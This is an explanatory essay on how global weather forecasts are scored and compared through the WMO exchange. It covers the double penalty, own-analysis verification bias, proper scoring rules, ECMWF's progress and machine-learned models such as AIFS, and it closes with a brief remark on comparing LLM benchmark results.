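Suppose a storm lowers the 500 hPa height by 100 metres at one of ten grid points. A model that predicts the storm at the right strength but puts it at the next point is wrong by 100 metres at both points, so its RMSE is 45 metres. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A model that predicts no storm is wrong at only one point, so its RMSE is 32 metres. JWGFVR gives the example of a high-resolution model that correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. The forecast scores poorly on most standard measures but could be very useful to someone writing a public forecast.

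How much a misplaced weather system raises the MSE depends on the system's size. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) treats a feature as a wave of amplitude $A$ and gives the MSE as $A^2(1-\cos\varphi)$, where $\varphi$ is the shift expressed as an angle. A forecast that leaves the wave out has an MSE of $A^2/2$, so a shifted wave scores worse than no wave once the shift exceeds 60 degrees, or one sixth of a wavelength. That is 500 kilometres for a wave 3,000 kilometres long, but only 33 kilometres for a wave 200 kilometres long.

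In the paper, the penalty for a 50-kilometre position error is 1,600 times higher for a 200-kilometre wave than for a planetary wave of about 8,000 kilometres. That figure relies on an approximation for small shifts, and the full formula gives about 1,300. WMO's common grid is too coarse to represent a 200-kilometre wave, so modern models avoid the worst of the double penalty in the exchanged scores. The penalty still applies to systems several hundred kilometres across, which a model can easily misplace after a few days.

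When a centre refines its grid, its forecasts contain more small features, which can end up in the wrong place. Its RMSE may therefore improve less than its forecasts do, or get worse.

### Why the measures of forecast activity are optional

WMO doesn't say why the activity measures are only recommended, but simplicity is the most likely reason. Activity is also harder to interpret than an error, because neither a high nor a low value is good in itself. Readers have to compare the forecast's activity with that of the analysis, so a centre whose analysis is too smooth could pass this test with a forecast that is also too smooth.

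The mandatory scores only partly determine a forecast's activity, $\sigma_f$. Solving the formula for $\sigma_f$ from $r$, the RMSE and the real variability usually gives two answers. With Thorpe's values, an RMSE of 54.8 metres fits both a realistic activity of 94 metres and an activity of only 62 metres. The lower value would be implausible for a modern model, but it can't be ruled out from $r$ and the RMSE alone.

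Thépaut (2015), in *Verification scores including polar verification*, compared several centres' forecasts of the 500 hPa height over the Arctic and concluded that their activity levels differed significantly. The centres' analyses had similar activity, but the Canadian and French models gained activity as the forecasts went on. He suggested that the other models might be underactive. Some of the differences in RMSE over the Arctic may therefore reflect how active each model was rather than how well it forecast.

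### How a centre's own analysis can flatter its forecasts

Each centre scores its forecasts against its own analysis, which starts from a short forecast by the same model. In a simplified case with a single observation $o$ and a short forecast $b$, the analysis is

$$a = b + K(o-b)$$

The fraction $K$ is the weight the centre gives the observation. If the centre scores the short forecast against this analysis, the measured error is $a-b = K(o-b)$. Suppose the observation is correct and the forecast is 10 metres away from it. The measured error is 5 metres with $K = 0.5$ and only 1 metre with $K = 0.1$. With $K = 0$ the centre ignores the observation, and the measured error is zero. Real systems weigh millions of observations together, but an analysis still stays close to the model wherever observations are few or the centre gives them little weight.

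The short forecast used for the analysis usually covers only a few hours, while the shortest upper-air forecast that WMO requires centres to score covers 24. The effect lasts longer than a few hours because each analysis builds on the one before, so that a forecast and the analysis used to check it can inherit the same mistakes. Hotta, Kadowaki and colleagues (2020), in *"Twin-analysis" verification*, write the relationship as

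$$MSE_{\text{own analysis}} = F^2 + A^2 - 2\rho FA$$

where $F$ is the true RMSE of the forecast, $A$ is the true RMSE of the analysis and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If $F$ is 10 metres and $A$ is 6, the measured RMSE is 11.7 metres when the errors are unrelated. At $\rho = 0.5$ it is 8.7 metres, although neither the forecast nor the analysis has improved.

To measure how much this matters in practice, Hotta and colleagues ran the Japan Meteorological Agency's analysis system twice. Both runs used the same model and observations, but the runs started from independent first guesses and continued long enough before the test to be equally good. The team then scored the forecasts from one run against the analyses from each. Any difference between the two sets of scores had to come from the history a forecast shares with the analysis from its own run.

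The forecasts scored better against their own run's analyses. The advantage lasted about a day for 500 hPa height and 250 hPa wind speed, and three days or more for 850 hPa temperature and 700 hPa humidity. In one-day forecasts of 500 hPa height, it was about as large as the effect of adding or removing one AMSU-A, a satellite instrument used to measure temperature. The experiment probably understates the problem, because both runs used the same model and so shared its systematic errors.

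This loophole can also worsen a centre's scores when its system improves. If the centre adds satellite data from a region with few observations, its analysis there moves away from the model and towards the truth, so its forecasts look worse against that analysis. Hotta and colleagues cite a 2001 ECMWF study that found such an apparent decline even though the short forecasts fitted the observations better. They suggest that centres ignore declines in scores against their own analysis for forecasts up to about one day ahead, though they admit this advice may be controversial. A developer who followed it would need observations to detect real declines at that range.

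A centre that exploited the loophole for long would harm its own forecasts. If it gave observations too little weight, its forecasts would start from worse analyses and would score worse at longer ranges and when verified against radiosondes.

### Choosing the headline

A centre with hundreds of scores can usually find one that went up. Suppose it compares two equally good versions of its model on 20 independent scores and calls a result significant if luck would produce it only 5 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one significant result is 64 per cent. Weather scores are related to one another, so the real chance is lower, but the centre can still be tempted to report only the scores that improved.

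A forecasting centre can truthfully announce either progress or a standstill for the same forecasts, depending on which standard score it chooses. Thorpe reports that ECMWF's anomaly correlation for the northern extratropics stayed roughly constant for more than three years from the end of 2009, while the RMSE largely continued to fall.

Unusual weather explains much of the disagreement. If forecast and analysis have the same activity, $ACT$, the formula for the MSE becomes

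$$r = 1 - \frac{RMSE^2}{2\,ACT^2}$$

The correlation therefore rises when the atmosphere has larger anomalies, even if the RMSE stays the same. According to Thorpe, about 2.9 metres of extra activity added one percentage point to the correlation. The atmosphere was unusually active from mid-2009 to mid-2011, so the three-year period began with a very high correlation that was hard for later forecasts to exceed. Forecasts from the ERA-Interim system also had unusually high correlations at that time, and new model versions could not have caused this because that system was fixed.

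Thorpe concludes that the standstill was "probably erroneous" and that readers should look at the correlation, the RMSE and the activity together. This conclusion suited ECMWF, where the article was written. But ECMWF had itself drawn attention to the less flattering score, and the comparison with ERA-Interim supports its explanation.

Choosing a single score is especially risky for yes-or-no events. JWGFVR gives an invented year of rain forecasts with 82 hits, 23 misses, 38 false alarms and 222 correct rejections. The hit rate is 78 per cent. A forecaster who predicted rain every day would raise it to 100 per cent, but 71 per cent of the rain forecasts would be wrong. JWGFVR warns that forecasters can artificially improve the hit rate this way and recommends reading it with the share of false alarms. In the surface exchange, centres send all four counts, so users can calculate both.

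### Tuning the model to what the exchange measures

The clearest documented trade-off between scored and unscored weather concerns the air near the ground. On a cold, clear night, a layer of heavy air settles over the surface and mixes little with the air above. Many weather models mix this layer more strongly than observations justify. *Why is it so difficult to represent stably stratified conditions* (Sandu, Beljaars and colleagues, 2013) traces the practice to work at ECMWF in the 1990s. The extra mixing raised the forecast surface temperatures. It also increased the drag on the air, which damped weather systems and improved the scores for the 500 hPa height.

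But the extra mixing made other parts of the forecast worse. The layer of stable air became too deep in the models, the fast winds that form at night a few hundred metres up became too weak, and the wind turned too little with height. To test whether ECMWF still needed the extra mixing, Sandu and colleagues ran ten-day forecasts for July 2010 and January 2011 with less of it. The winds in the stable layer improved, but the large-scale flow and surface temperatures got worse. They concluded that the extra mixing was still making up for errors elsewhere in the model, such as too little drag from mountains. ECMWF later reported that its model and those of the British, American and Japanese centres still mixed too strongly.

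Sandu and colleagues say that the model's storms would have been too active without the extra mixing, so at least some of the damping corrected a real fault, but we can't tell how much from the RMSE. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the model is 10 per cent too active. Reducing its activity to the right level makes the forecasts more realistic and lowers the RMSE by about 5 per cent. Reducing it by the same amount again makes the model 10 per cent too quiet, which is less realistic, but still lowers the RMSE by nearly 5 per cent more.

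The exchange may have favoured the compromise, because it covered the 500 hPa height from early on and included no surface variables until after 2012. However, ECMWF also wanted better surface temperatures, which would not have improved its scores in the exchange at the time. The centres discussed the drawbacks in journals and newsletters, and ECMWF's own scientists measured them in experiments. This looks like ordinary tuning, in which developers accept a known error because removing it would make the whole forecast worse.

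### No documented case of deliberate gaming

There appears to be no documented case of a centre deliberately smoothing its forecasts, weakening its analysis or withholding results to rank higher in the exchange. Bonavita and Geer describe the gaming of RMSE as a possibility but accuse nobody. The lack of documented cases is only moderate evidence of good behaviour, because centres calculate most of their own scores with software that nobody has to inspect, and a centre that damped its model slightly could give a respectable scientific reason.

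The British Met Office provides better evidence, because it moved in the opposite direction. ENDGame, its new method for calculating air motion, significantly increased the variability of mid-latitude weather in the model and so reduced a known bias, according to Walters (2017). Met Office's *ENDGame* attributes the extra detail in cyclones, fronts and jet streams partly to reduced damping. Thépaut's charts from March 2015 also show that activity in the Met Office's forecasts had recently risen, probably because of the same change.

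Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has 90 per cent of the real variability and a correlation of 0.83. Raising its variability to the realistic level increases the RMSE by nearly 4 per cent, and the correlation would have to rise to 0.84 just to offset that increase. A centre interested only in its RMSE would have had a reason to keep the damping.

### What keeps the centres honest

A trick that improves one score often damages another. Damping lowers the RMSE but makes strong winds and heavy rain too rare in the forecasts, which leads to misses in the surface exchange. Centres also use many scores when they decide whether to adopt a change. Benjamin (2015) describes a test that he says the American national centre and others share: a change must help in at least some conditions and do no harm in others. Developers check this in different regions and seasons, at different times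 of day and against different kinds of observations. The test can detect only harm to what they measure, and the extra mixing survived because removing it failed the test for the large-scale flow.

Radiosondes help with the own-analysis problem because no centre's model produces their readings. If a forecast improves against the centre's analysis but not against radiosondes, the gain is suspect. But smoothing a forecast can still lower its RMSE, whatever the reference. Radiosondes also help least over the oceans and other regions with few stations, where the analysis depends most on the model.

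The exchange scores forecasts issued before the weather happens, so it tests every model on cases that did not exist during its development. A developer can adjust a model until it does well on past winters, but next winter will bring different storms. Testing on new cases prevents a centre from fitting its forecasts to known outcomes. The centre can still improve some scores without knowing the outcome, for example by reducing its forecast anomalies by a tenth.

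Outsiders can recalculate some scores from archived forecasts. The American weather agency NOAA has a continuous record, starting in 1996, of scores it calculated by one method for the models of several centres, including ECMWF and the US Navy. NOAA uses a 2.5-degree grid and an older climatology, so its scores may differ from the official ones, but if a centre reports a sudden improvement, it should show up in NOAA's scores too. Thépaut's comparison used forecast fields that ECMWF had received from other centres, so an outsider can measure a model's activity even if its centre doesn't report it. This requires access to the fields, and ECMWF had enough of Japan's only from 2012.

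NOAA's record compares each model with its own analysis, so it has the same loophole as the exchange. A second American comparison, Zhu's *Global Model Verification*, scores the American, British and ECMWF models against the average of the three centres' analyses, so each centre has only a third of the influence over the reference. A fourth centre scored this way would be at a disadvantage because the average would not include its own analysis.

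Finally, the users of the forecasts notice faults that do not show up in a hemispheric average. The United Kingdom helps to fund ECMWF as a member state, and its national service, the Met Office, runs a rival model. Met Office (2013) reports that its forecasters widely used ECMWF's products to check their own model. It was also developing a gridded forecast product from ECMWF's data, including maximum gusts, rainfall and daily temperature extremes up to seven days ahead. Smoothing would make forecasts of these variables worse. It is hard to say how strongly such users influence a centre's decisions, but they compare ECMWF's forecasts with another model every day and would probably notice if the forecasts became too smooth.

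### What proper scoring rules can and cannot prevent

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery set out the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007).

The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is $p$ but reports $q$. Her expected score, where lower is better, is

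$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The last term is smallest when $q = p$. If she believes the probability is 70 per cent and reports that, her expected score is 0.21. If she reports 100 per cent, it rises to 0.30. If the score were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, she would expect 0.42 for reporting 70 per cent and 0.30 for reporting 100 per cent. That score is improper because it rewards her for reporting more certainty than she has.

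The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which WMO requires for ensembles, extends this idea to a whole distribution. An ensemble with the right probabilities can't improve its expected CRPS by pulling all its members towards the climatology, as long as an independent reference decides the outcome. This removes much of the reward for smoothing. The table compares three forecasts with a correlation of 0.6, in units of $\sigma_v$, assuming normally distributed weather and an ensemble with many members:

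| Forecast | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|
| Single forecast with realistic variability | 0.71 |
| Single forecast with anomalies multiplied by 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Ensemble with the right probabilities | 0.45 |

The ensemble does best because it reports the uncertainty. But the damped single forecast still beats the realistic one, since the CRPS of a single forecast is its absolute error. The RMSE similarly favours smooth forecasts. The expected squared error is lowest for the mean of the probability distribution a forecaster actually believes, and that mean is smooth because it averages over all the places where a storm might go. A centre that damps its forecasts may therefore be honestly giving the forecast it expects to have the smallest error, even though a forecaster wanted to see one realistic atmosphere.

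A proper score also works as intended only if the forecaster can't influence the outcome used to check the forecast. When a centre's forecasts are scored against its own analysis, its best strategy is to predict that analysis, including any errors the analysis shares with the model. A proper score can't make a centre work on a variable that nobody scores, or stop it from publishing scores only for its best regions.

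Selecting cases after the outcomes are known can turn a proper score into an improper one. Suppose a newspaper evaluates storm forecasts only on days when a storm occurred. If $q$ is the forecast probability of a storm, the Brier score on those days is $(1-q)^2$, so the best strategy is to forecast a storm with certainty every day. The false alarms fall on days the newspaper leaves out. WMO avoids this by averaging over all the forecasts that verify in a month, whatever the weather.

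Rankings can also weaken the incentive to be honest. If two centres both believe that the probability of rain is 70 per cent, one of them can report 71 per cent in a one-day contest and beat the other whenever it rains, which it expects to happen 70 per cent of the time. Over hundreds of forecasts this advantage disappears, and a centre that exaggerates by a larger amount loses.

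## What the exchanged scores have shown about progress

Weather forecasts have improved for more than four decades. Meteorologists often describe this as one extra day of useful forecast per decade, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. According to Thorpe, the anomaly correlation of ECMWF's six-day forecasts has risen by about 7.5 percentage points a decade, which fits this rule. If the correlation falls by 8 points between day six and day seven, that rise equals slightly less than one extra day of forecast.

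### The long series

ECMWF's main series starts in 1981, probably about eleven years before the exchange began. It records how many days ahead ECMWF's forecasts of the 500 hPa height keep an anomaly correlation above 80 per cent, for Europe and for each hemisphere outside the tropics. Anyone who builds a long series from the exchanged scores instead has to allow for the change of grid and climatology around 2012.

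The size of a gain measured in days depends on the correlation threshold. If the correlation is falling by 5 points a day when it reaches one threshold and by 10 points a day when it reaches a lower one, an improvement of 2 points adds 0.4 days at the first threshold and 0.2 at the second. ECMWF uses 80 per cent for its own headline score but 86 per cent to compare centres, because some centres' forecasts end before their correlation has fallen to 80 per cent.

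In the early 1980s, forecasts for the southern hemisphere were much worse than those for the northern hemisphere, but the gap had nearly closed by the early 2000s. Meteorologists mainly credit satellites, which observe the southern oceans just as well as the north, and better methods of using satellite data in the analysis. When NOAA-11's sounding instrument failed in 1999, errors in the south rose at most centres, which supports this explanation. The early gap may even have been wider than the scores indicated, because forecasts look more accurate than they are when scored against analyses based on few observations.

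Progress in forecasting conditions near the ground matters more to most users, but the exchange covered it late. ECMWF's own measure is the share of five-day ensemble forecasts of two-metre temperature outside the tropics with a CRPS above 5 degrees. This share fell from about 7 per cent to 3 per cent in 20 years, but it is still about twice as high in winter as in summer.

### Comparing new forecasts with a fixed system

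A run of good scores can come from a better model, better observations or easier weather. To separate these causes, ECMWF compares its current forecasts with forecasts from ERA5, the reanalysis that replaced ERA-Interim. ERA5 uses one version of ECMWF's forecasting system, from 2016, for all dates. ECMWF starts forecasts from the ERA5 analyses and scores them in the same way as those of its current physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). If $E$ is the error of each forecast, the relative skill is

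$$S = 1 - \frac{E_{IFS}}{E_{ERA5}}$$

The following figures are invented:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 forecast error | 40 m | 36 m |
| IFS forecast error | 36 m | 31.5 m |
| Relative skill of the IFS | 10% | 12.5% |

The IFS error fell by 12.5 per cent. The ERA5 error fell by 10 per cent even though nobody had changed that system, so most of the IFS gain came from easier weather or better observations. The rest, a reduction of about 3 per cent, came from changes to the IFS. For some scores ECMWF subtracts the ERA5 score instead of dividing by it. It might report, for example, that IFS rain forecasts stay useful for a day longer than those from ERA5.

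The comparison with ERA5 forecasts changes the interpretation of some of ECMWF's recent results. In the year to May 2025, the average position error of ECMWF's three-day tropical cyclone forecasts was the smallest so far, just under 150 kilometres. However, the error relative to ERA5 had been roughly constant for several years, and ECMWF attributes the record partly to a season of more predictable storms. One of the main scores for ECMWF's rain forecasts declined from 2022, but the score for the ERA5 forecasts declined too, so the weather was the likely cause.

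ECMWF's upgrade of November 2024 shows how much the choice of measure matters. The number of days above 80 per cent showed no clear improvement, but the six-day RMSE reached its lowest value in both hemispheres. ECMWF says that easier weather probably helped in the southern hemisphere, because a forecast that repeated the starting conditions for six days also did slightly better. In the northern hemisphere that forecast got worse, so the fall in ECMWF's error is more convincing. Relative to ERA5, the five-day ensemble forecasts of the upper air reached their highest skill so far.

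Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, call this the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee, on which national weather services are represented, dated the last gain as large to an upgrade only "several years ago". The dates may differ because the committee was referring to skill in general, not specifically to upper-air ensemble scores.

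The upgrade improved the CRPS of northern winter wind forecasts by 12 per cent at day one, partly by increasing the spread of the ensemble near the ground. But ECMWF later noticed that some ensemble members were producing rather extreme scenarios, and it expects to reduce the spread again.

The ERA5 comparison can't separate better observations from easier weather, because both improve the ERA5 forecasts. Any gain from a new satellite that the 2016 system can't use also counts as an improvement in the IFS. In addition, ECMWF still scores its upper-air forecasts against its own analysis. When it added many more satellite wind measurements in 2023, its forecasts of tropical surface winds seemed to get worse against that analysis. ECMWF explained in that year's evaluation report that the forecasts and the analysis now had fewer errors in common, and that the forecasts had not got worse when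 compared with observations.

ECMWF's forecasts for past dates give a rough idea of how much the starting analysis matters. ECMWF regularly runs its current model on the previous 20 years to see how well it would have done. In these runs, the skill of temperature forecasts for the third week ahead rose markedly in 2020–2021. ECMWF attributes the rise mainly to starting the runs from ERA5 instead of ERA-Interim.

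### The gap between centres

ECMWF has usually led the exchange for large-scale weather outside the tropics, but its lead has varied. In 2001, Lalaurette and Ferranti described the lead at day six as the widest since the exchange began. In 2023, ECMWF found that its lead for the 500 hPa height was "decreasing somewhat". In 2025, after the November 2024 upgrade, Haiden and Chevallier reported that the lead had grown again. In the comparison at 86 per cent, the lead was about a third of a day, or roughly three years of progress at the usual rate.

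The ranking of centres depends on the variable and on the reference used for verification. Against radiosondes, the German weather service, DWD, tends to have the smallest one-day errors for some variables, though only slightly. In the tropics, ECMWF does not lead for two-day forecasts of the 850 hPa wind when each centre is verified against its own analysis, but it has the smallest overall error against radiosondes. ECMWF explains that smoother analyses and forecasts can reduce the tropical RMSE, but less so when the reference is an observation. This explanation favours ECMWF's own forecasts, but it is consistent with how the RMSE treats smooth forecasts.

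ECMWF is not always ahead near the ground. DWD has better ensemble forecasts of two-metre temperature than ECMWF at short range, and ECMWF leads for ensemble forecasts of rain only from day five. The rain comparison uses other centres' forecasts on coarser grids, and ECMWF warns that differences in how the centres produced those grids may affect the short-range scores.

A finer grid does not seem to explain ECMWF's lead in the upper air. ECMWF also runs a version of its model for air quality, with a grid spacing of 40 kilometres instead of 9 and without the ensemble of analyses used for its main forecasts. According to ECMWF, this version forecasts the 500 hPa height five days ahead about as well as the best of the other global centres, most of which use much finer grids. The grid and the missing ensemble are not the only differences, because the air-quality version also treats dust and smoke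 differently. Still, the comparison suggests that a larger computer alone would not be enough for another centre to catch up.

### Did comparison make the forecasts better?

The lead centre's purpose includes helping centres to "compare and improve their forecasts", according to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification*. It is hard to test whether the exchange has helped them improve. Nearly all the large centres take part, so there is no good control group. Computers, satellites and analysis methods improved during the same decades, and ECMWF's scores were already rising in the 1980s. The best evidence would be a case where a centre changed its forecasting system and named a rival's score as the reason.

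In the clearest documented response, ECMWF's comparison of tropical winds led the Canadian centre to change its interpolation, which corrected the scores but did not change the forecasts.

It is less certain that comparison with other centres prompted ECMWF's work on temperature near the ground. In 2023, ECMWF reported that other centres had partly taken the lead for surface variables, especially at short range. In November 2024, it began to use two-metre temperatures from weather stations, day and night, in its main atmospheric analysis. Its northern winter forecasts of two-metre temperature improved by 11 per cent at day one, measured by the CRPS, and the advisory committee noted that the gap to the leading centres had narrowed. This sequence suggests that the comparison may have played a part, but ECMWF doesn't mention rivals' scores among its reasons for the change. It had also wanted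 better surface temperatures since at least the 1990s, when its scientists added extra mixing partly for that purpose.

The comparisons reach people with influence over ECMWF, which presents its results to its advisory committee each year. In October 2025 the committee congratulated ECMWF on increasing its lead in upper-air forecasts, but noted that its near-surface forecasts, particularly of rain, were behind those of some other centres. In ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, Matthieu Chevallier, the head of forecast evaluation, calls evaluation "a key driver of our work" and says that user feedback greatly enriches it. His statement is general and he is in charge of the evaluation, so it is weak evidence that a particular ranking led to a particular change.

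### The American response to Hurricane Sandy

Hurricane Sandy hit New Jersey on 29 October 2012. About a week earlier, ECMWF's model was forecasting that the storm would turn west into the American coast. The main American model forecast that the storm would stay out at sea, and only predicted the turn several days after ECMWF's model did. The difference publicly embarrassed the American weather service, and critics used it to argue that the United States had fallen behind Europe.

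Congress responded to the damage from Sandy in January 2013 with an emergency spending law that included money for NOAA's forecasting and computers. In 2017 it passed a broader law that required NOAA to give priority to improving its weather forecasts. In June 2019, more than six years after the storm, NOAA replaced the part of its global model that calculates how the air moves.

Sandy clearly led to the 2013 funding, since Congress passed that law because of the storm. The link to the new model is weaker, because NOAA had technical reasons to replace a design from the 1980s and might have done so anyway, perhaps later. We also can't tell from one storm which fault NOAA needed to fix. A track forecast can fail because of the starting analysis, the grid spacing or the way the model represents clouds, and each needs a different fix.

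The exchanged scores were at most a secondary reason for Congress's reaction after Sandy. ECMWF had led in the exchange for more than a decade before the storm without a comparable reaction. But critics could use the scores to argue that the failure was part of a pattern rather than bad luck with one storm.

It is also hard to say how much the American response narrowed the gap. ECMWF did not name the centres that were catching up in 2023, and its lead had widened again by 2025. Comparison has helped centres find faults and given their funders a reason to spend more, but there is little evidence that it sped up the long-term trend.

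### Weather models that learn from past weather

Since about 2022, the most important new forecasting models have been machine-learned. A machine-learned model contains millions of adjustable numbers instead of equations for the physics of the atmosphere. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers to minimize the model's error in predicting each past state of the atmosphere from an earlier one, usually six hours before. To make a ten-day forecast, the model starts from a current analysis and repeats this six-hour step 40 times.

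*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that such models mostly depend on ERA5 and the operational analyses of the IFS for training and starting forecasts. Even a technology company's model therefore usually relies on a weather centre's observations, physics and analysis.

ECMWF's own machine-learned model is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). A version that makes single forecasts became operational on 25 February 2025, and an ensemble version with 51 members followed on 1 July. Both have a grid spacing of 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the IFS. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, report that the AIFS ensemble runs about ten times faster than the physics-based one.

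### What WeatherBench 2 took from the weather centres

In 2023, Google researchers released WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark for global weather models. ECMWF scientists helped design it. The benchmark follows much of the centres' established practice by comparing forecasts on a 1.5-degree grid, weighting points by area, and reporting scores such as the RMSE, the anomaly correlation and the CRPS. Developers can therefore compare a new model with the IFS without inventing a scoring method.

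WeatherBench 2 differs from the upper-air exchange in two ways. It calculates scores from forecast fields with open code, whereas WMO relies on each centre to score itself. Its main comparison also covers 2020, a year whose weather developers already know. They are supposed to keep that year out of the training data, but they can still try many versions of a model and publish the one that does best on it. The exchange scores forecasts that centres made before the weather happened, so centres can't select a model this way.

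### Which analysis should a machine-learned model be scored against?

WMO's rule that each centre scores its forecasts against its own analysis does not fit a model that has no analysis of its own. There are several possible substitutes:

- The analysis that supplied the starting state is easy to obtain, but the forecast shares some of its errors.
- ERA5 suits a model that trained on it. It puts a model that starts from another analysis at a disadvantage, especially in the first day or two.
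- Radiosondes and surface stations don't depend on any model, but they cover the oceans poorly.
- An average of several centres' analyses, as in Zhu's comparison, still favours the centres included.

WeatherBench 2 scores models that start from ERA5 against ERA5, and the IFS against ECMWF's operational analysis. This is fair in that each model is compared with the reference closest to its own starting state, but the two references differ, so small differences in score at short range don't mean much.

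Using one analysis for both models does not remove the problem. Suppose a physics-based and a machine-learned model start from the same analysis and both have a true error of 10 metres after one day, while the verifying analysis has an error of 6 metres. The physics-based model helped to produce the verifying analysis, so its errors are more strongly correlated with the analysis errors, at 0.5 compared with 0.3 for the machine-learned model. By the formula of Hotta and colleagues, the measured errors are 8.7 metres for the physics-based model and 10 metres for the machine-learned one, although the two forecasts are equally good. The bias could be smaller in practice, because a model trained on ERA5 learns some of the faults of the physics-based system that produced ERA5.

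For surface weather, ECMWF avoids most of this by scoring both kinds of model against weather stations. The wider question is still open. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Verification of AI-models in Operational Centers* (2025) lists "incestuousness of verification against own analysis" among the topics of an October 2025 workshop.

### Accuracy and smoothness

The best machine-learned models are now ahead of the IFS on the standard scores, by about a third of a day of lead time for the 500 hPa height in the northern extratropics. Haiden and Chevallier report that both versions of AIFS beat their IFS counterparts for most variables, typically with errors 5 to 15 per cent smaller in the medium range. For rain, the improvement is about 10 per cent, equivalent to half a day to a full day of lead time.

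Some of this lead may come from smoother forecasts. *Scale-dependent analysis of the accuracy-activity trade-off in AI weather forecasts* warns that training on squared or absolute errors can produce overly smooth fields, and that fair comparisons need a varied set of scores. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) adds that training on some measures can make a model predict too much rain. A score used in training is therefore a poor test of whether a model's forecasts look like real weather.

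In ECMWF's comparison, the anomaly correlations of AIFS and GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, lie between those of the single IFS forecast and the IFS ensemble average. The ensemble average scores better than the single forecast mainly because averaging smooths it, and the machine-learned models may also gain part of their advantage from smoothing.

ECMWF and its advisory committee also praise the machine-learned forecasts for being less "jumpy", meaning they change less from one day's run to the next. This isn't independent evidence of quality, because a centre that reduced all its forecast anomalies by 10 per cent would also reduce the differences between successive forecasts by 10 per cent.

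The ensemble results are harder to explain by smoothing, because the CRPS rewards smoothing much less in an ensemble. In July and August 2025, the AIFS ensemble had clearly better CRPS skill than the IFS ensemble for 850 hPa and two-metre temperature. ECMWF scored the two-metre temperatures against weather stations, so its analysis did not determine that result. Two summer months are a short test, but Haiden and Chevallier also describe better forecasts of winter temperatures in calm, stable weather, where the IFS has long had trouble. A substantial part of the lead therefore seems likely to be real.

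### Storms and other extremes

Tropical cyclones show the strengths and weaknesses of AIFS most clearly. From July 2024 to June 2025, the single AIFS forecast predicted their positions better than the IFS did, a gain of about half a day in lead time. But it made the storms too weak, and the IFS generally predicted their intensity better.

After about four days, the average error in central pressure, a measure of storm intensity, becomes smaller for AIFS than for the IFS. ECMWF attributes this change partly to IFS storms moving too slowly and taking too long to weaken. AIFS can therefore have the smaller error even though its own storms are still too weak.

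According to ECMWF slides, AIFS captures extremes but misses the magnitude of some types, and is limited by the quality of its training data. Its coarser grid probably contributes to the errors in magnitude. AIFS improves wind forecasts more over flat land than over complex terrain, where a 31-kilometre grid can't represent individual valleys. ECMWF says the IFS "remains indispensable" for high-resolution forecasts.

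### Why machine-learned models can get worse without changing

When a forecasting centre improves the analysis its forecasts start from, a physics-based model usually benefits, but a machine-learned model's forecasts can get worse because the new analysis may differ from the ones it was trained on. ECMWF found that machine-learned models tend to lose their lead over physics-based ones unless developers retrain the machine-learned models on more recent analyses. The IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, has now slightly overtaken Pangu, a machine-learned model from the Chinese company Huawei, in the upper air.

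AIFS had a more visible problem after it became operational, when it began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. Staff called this "rain pox". One cause, according to slides from ECMWF (2026), was a change in the soil moisture that a new version of the IFS supplied as a starting condition. The mandatory upper-air scores don't include rain, so they could have stayed good while forecasters saw obviously wrong rain on the map.

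In tests before the next IFS upgrade, the new analysis increased the old AIFS model's two-metre temperature errors by up to 20 per cent. According to the ECMWF Newsletter, ECMWF therefore trained a second version of AIFS partly on experimental analyses from the upgraded system, covering mid-May to September and December 2024. It introduced the upgrade and the new AIFS together on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

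If a machine-learned model's score falls on a trend chart, the weather may have been harder to forecast, or another team may have changed the analysis. Comparing the score with that of ERA5 forecasts helps show whether the weather was harder. To tell whether a change to the analysis could be responsible, the reader needs the dates of the training data and of each such change.

### Whether machine-learned models enter the exchange

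It is unclear whether any centre's official scores in the WMO exchange now come from machine-learned forecasts. In ECMWF's evaluation report of September 2025, the charts of exchanged scores label results only by centre. Results for AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu appear in separate charts, based on forecasts that ECMWF ran itself. This suggests that the exchange still mainly compared physics-based models then, but it doesn't rule out a machine-learned submission since.

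It is also unclear how the current rules apply to such models. Most of the scoring would work for any forecast of height, temperature or wind on a global grid, but the requirement to score forecasts against the centre's own analysis is harder to interpret. ECMWF could reasonably score AIFS against the IFS analysis, which it also produces. A company that starts its model from ECMWF's analysis has no obvious equivalent, and it would first need to be admitted to a system built around designated weather centres.

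WMO has been revising its verification procedures since 2023, originally to match new requirements for the forecasts that centres must share, according to WMO's *Task Team on Reviewing NWP Standardized Verification*. The discussion has since expanded to include machine-learned models, and Environment and Climate Change Canada said the October 2025 workshop would inform the revision. After the workshop, researchers from several countries planned to compare machine-learned and physics-based models on a shared global dataset. They will look at extremes, physical consistency and regions that earlier studies neglected, such as Africa and South Asia, and want to avoid any overlap between training and test data. WMO expects the results to support future verification standards.

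The project will include forecasts from each centre's usual starting state, or analysis, and from a common one. If two models start from the same analysis, differences between their forecasts come from the models. If a model does much better from its usual analysis than from the common one, part of its normal advantage comes from its usual analysis.

The agenda of a WMO committee meeting in Bonn in July 2026 included technical guidance on AI, contributions from "non-traditional" sources, and manual amendments for the November session in Geneva. WMO lists these topics without describing the proposals, so it is unclear from the agenda whether the amendments cover machine-learned models.

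## Why published AI evaluation results are hard to compare

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores with almost every new model. A benchmark is a set of test tasks, such as mathematics problems to solve or software bugs to fix. The companies run some benchmarks themselves and independent organisations run others, but they follow no shared rulebook like WMO's manual. Two scores on the same benchmark can therefore come from different procedures, and can differ widely even for the same model.

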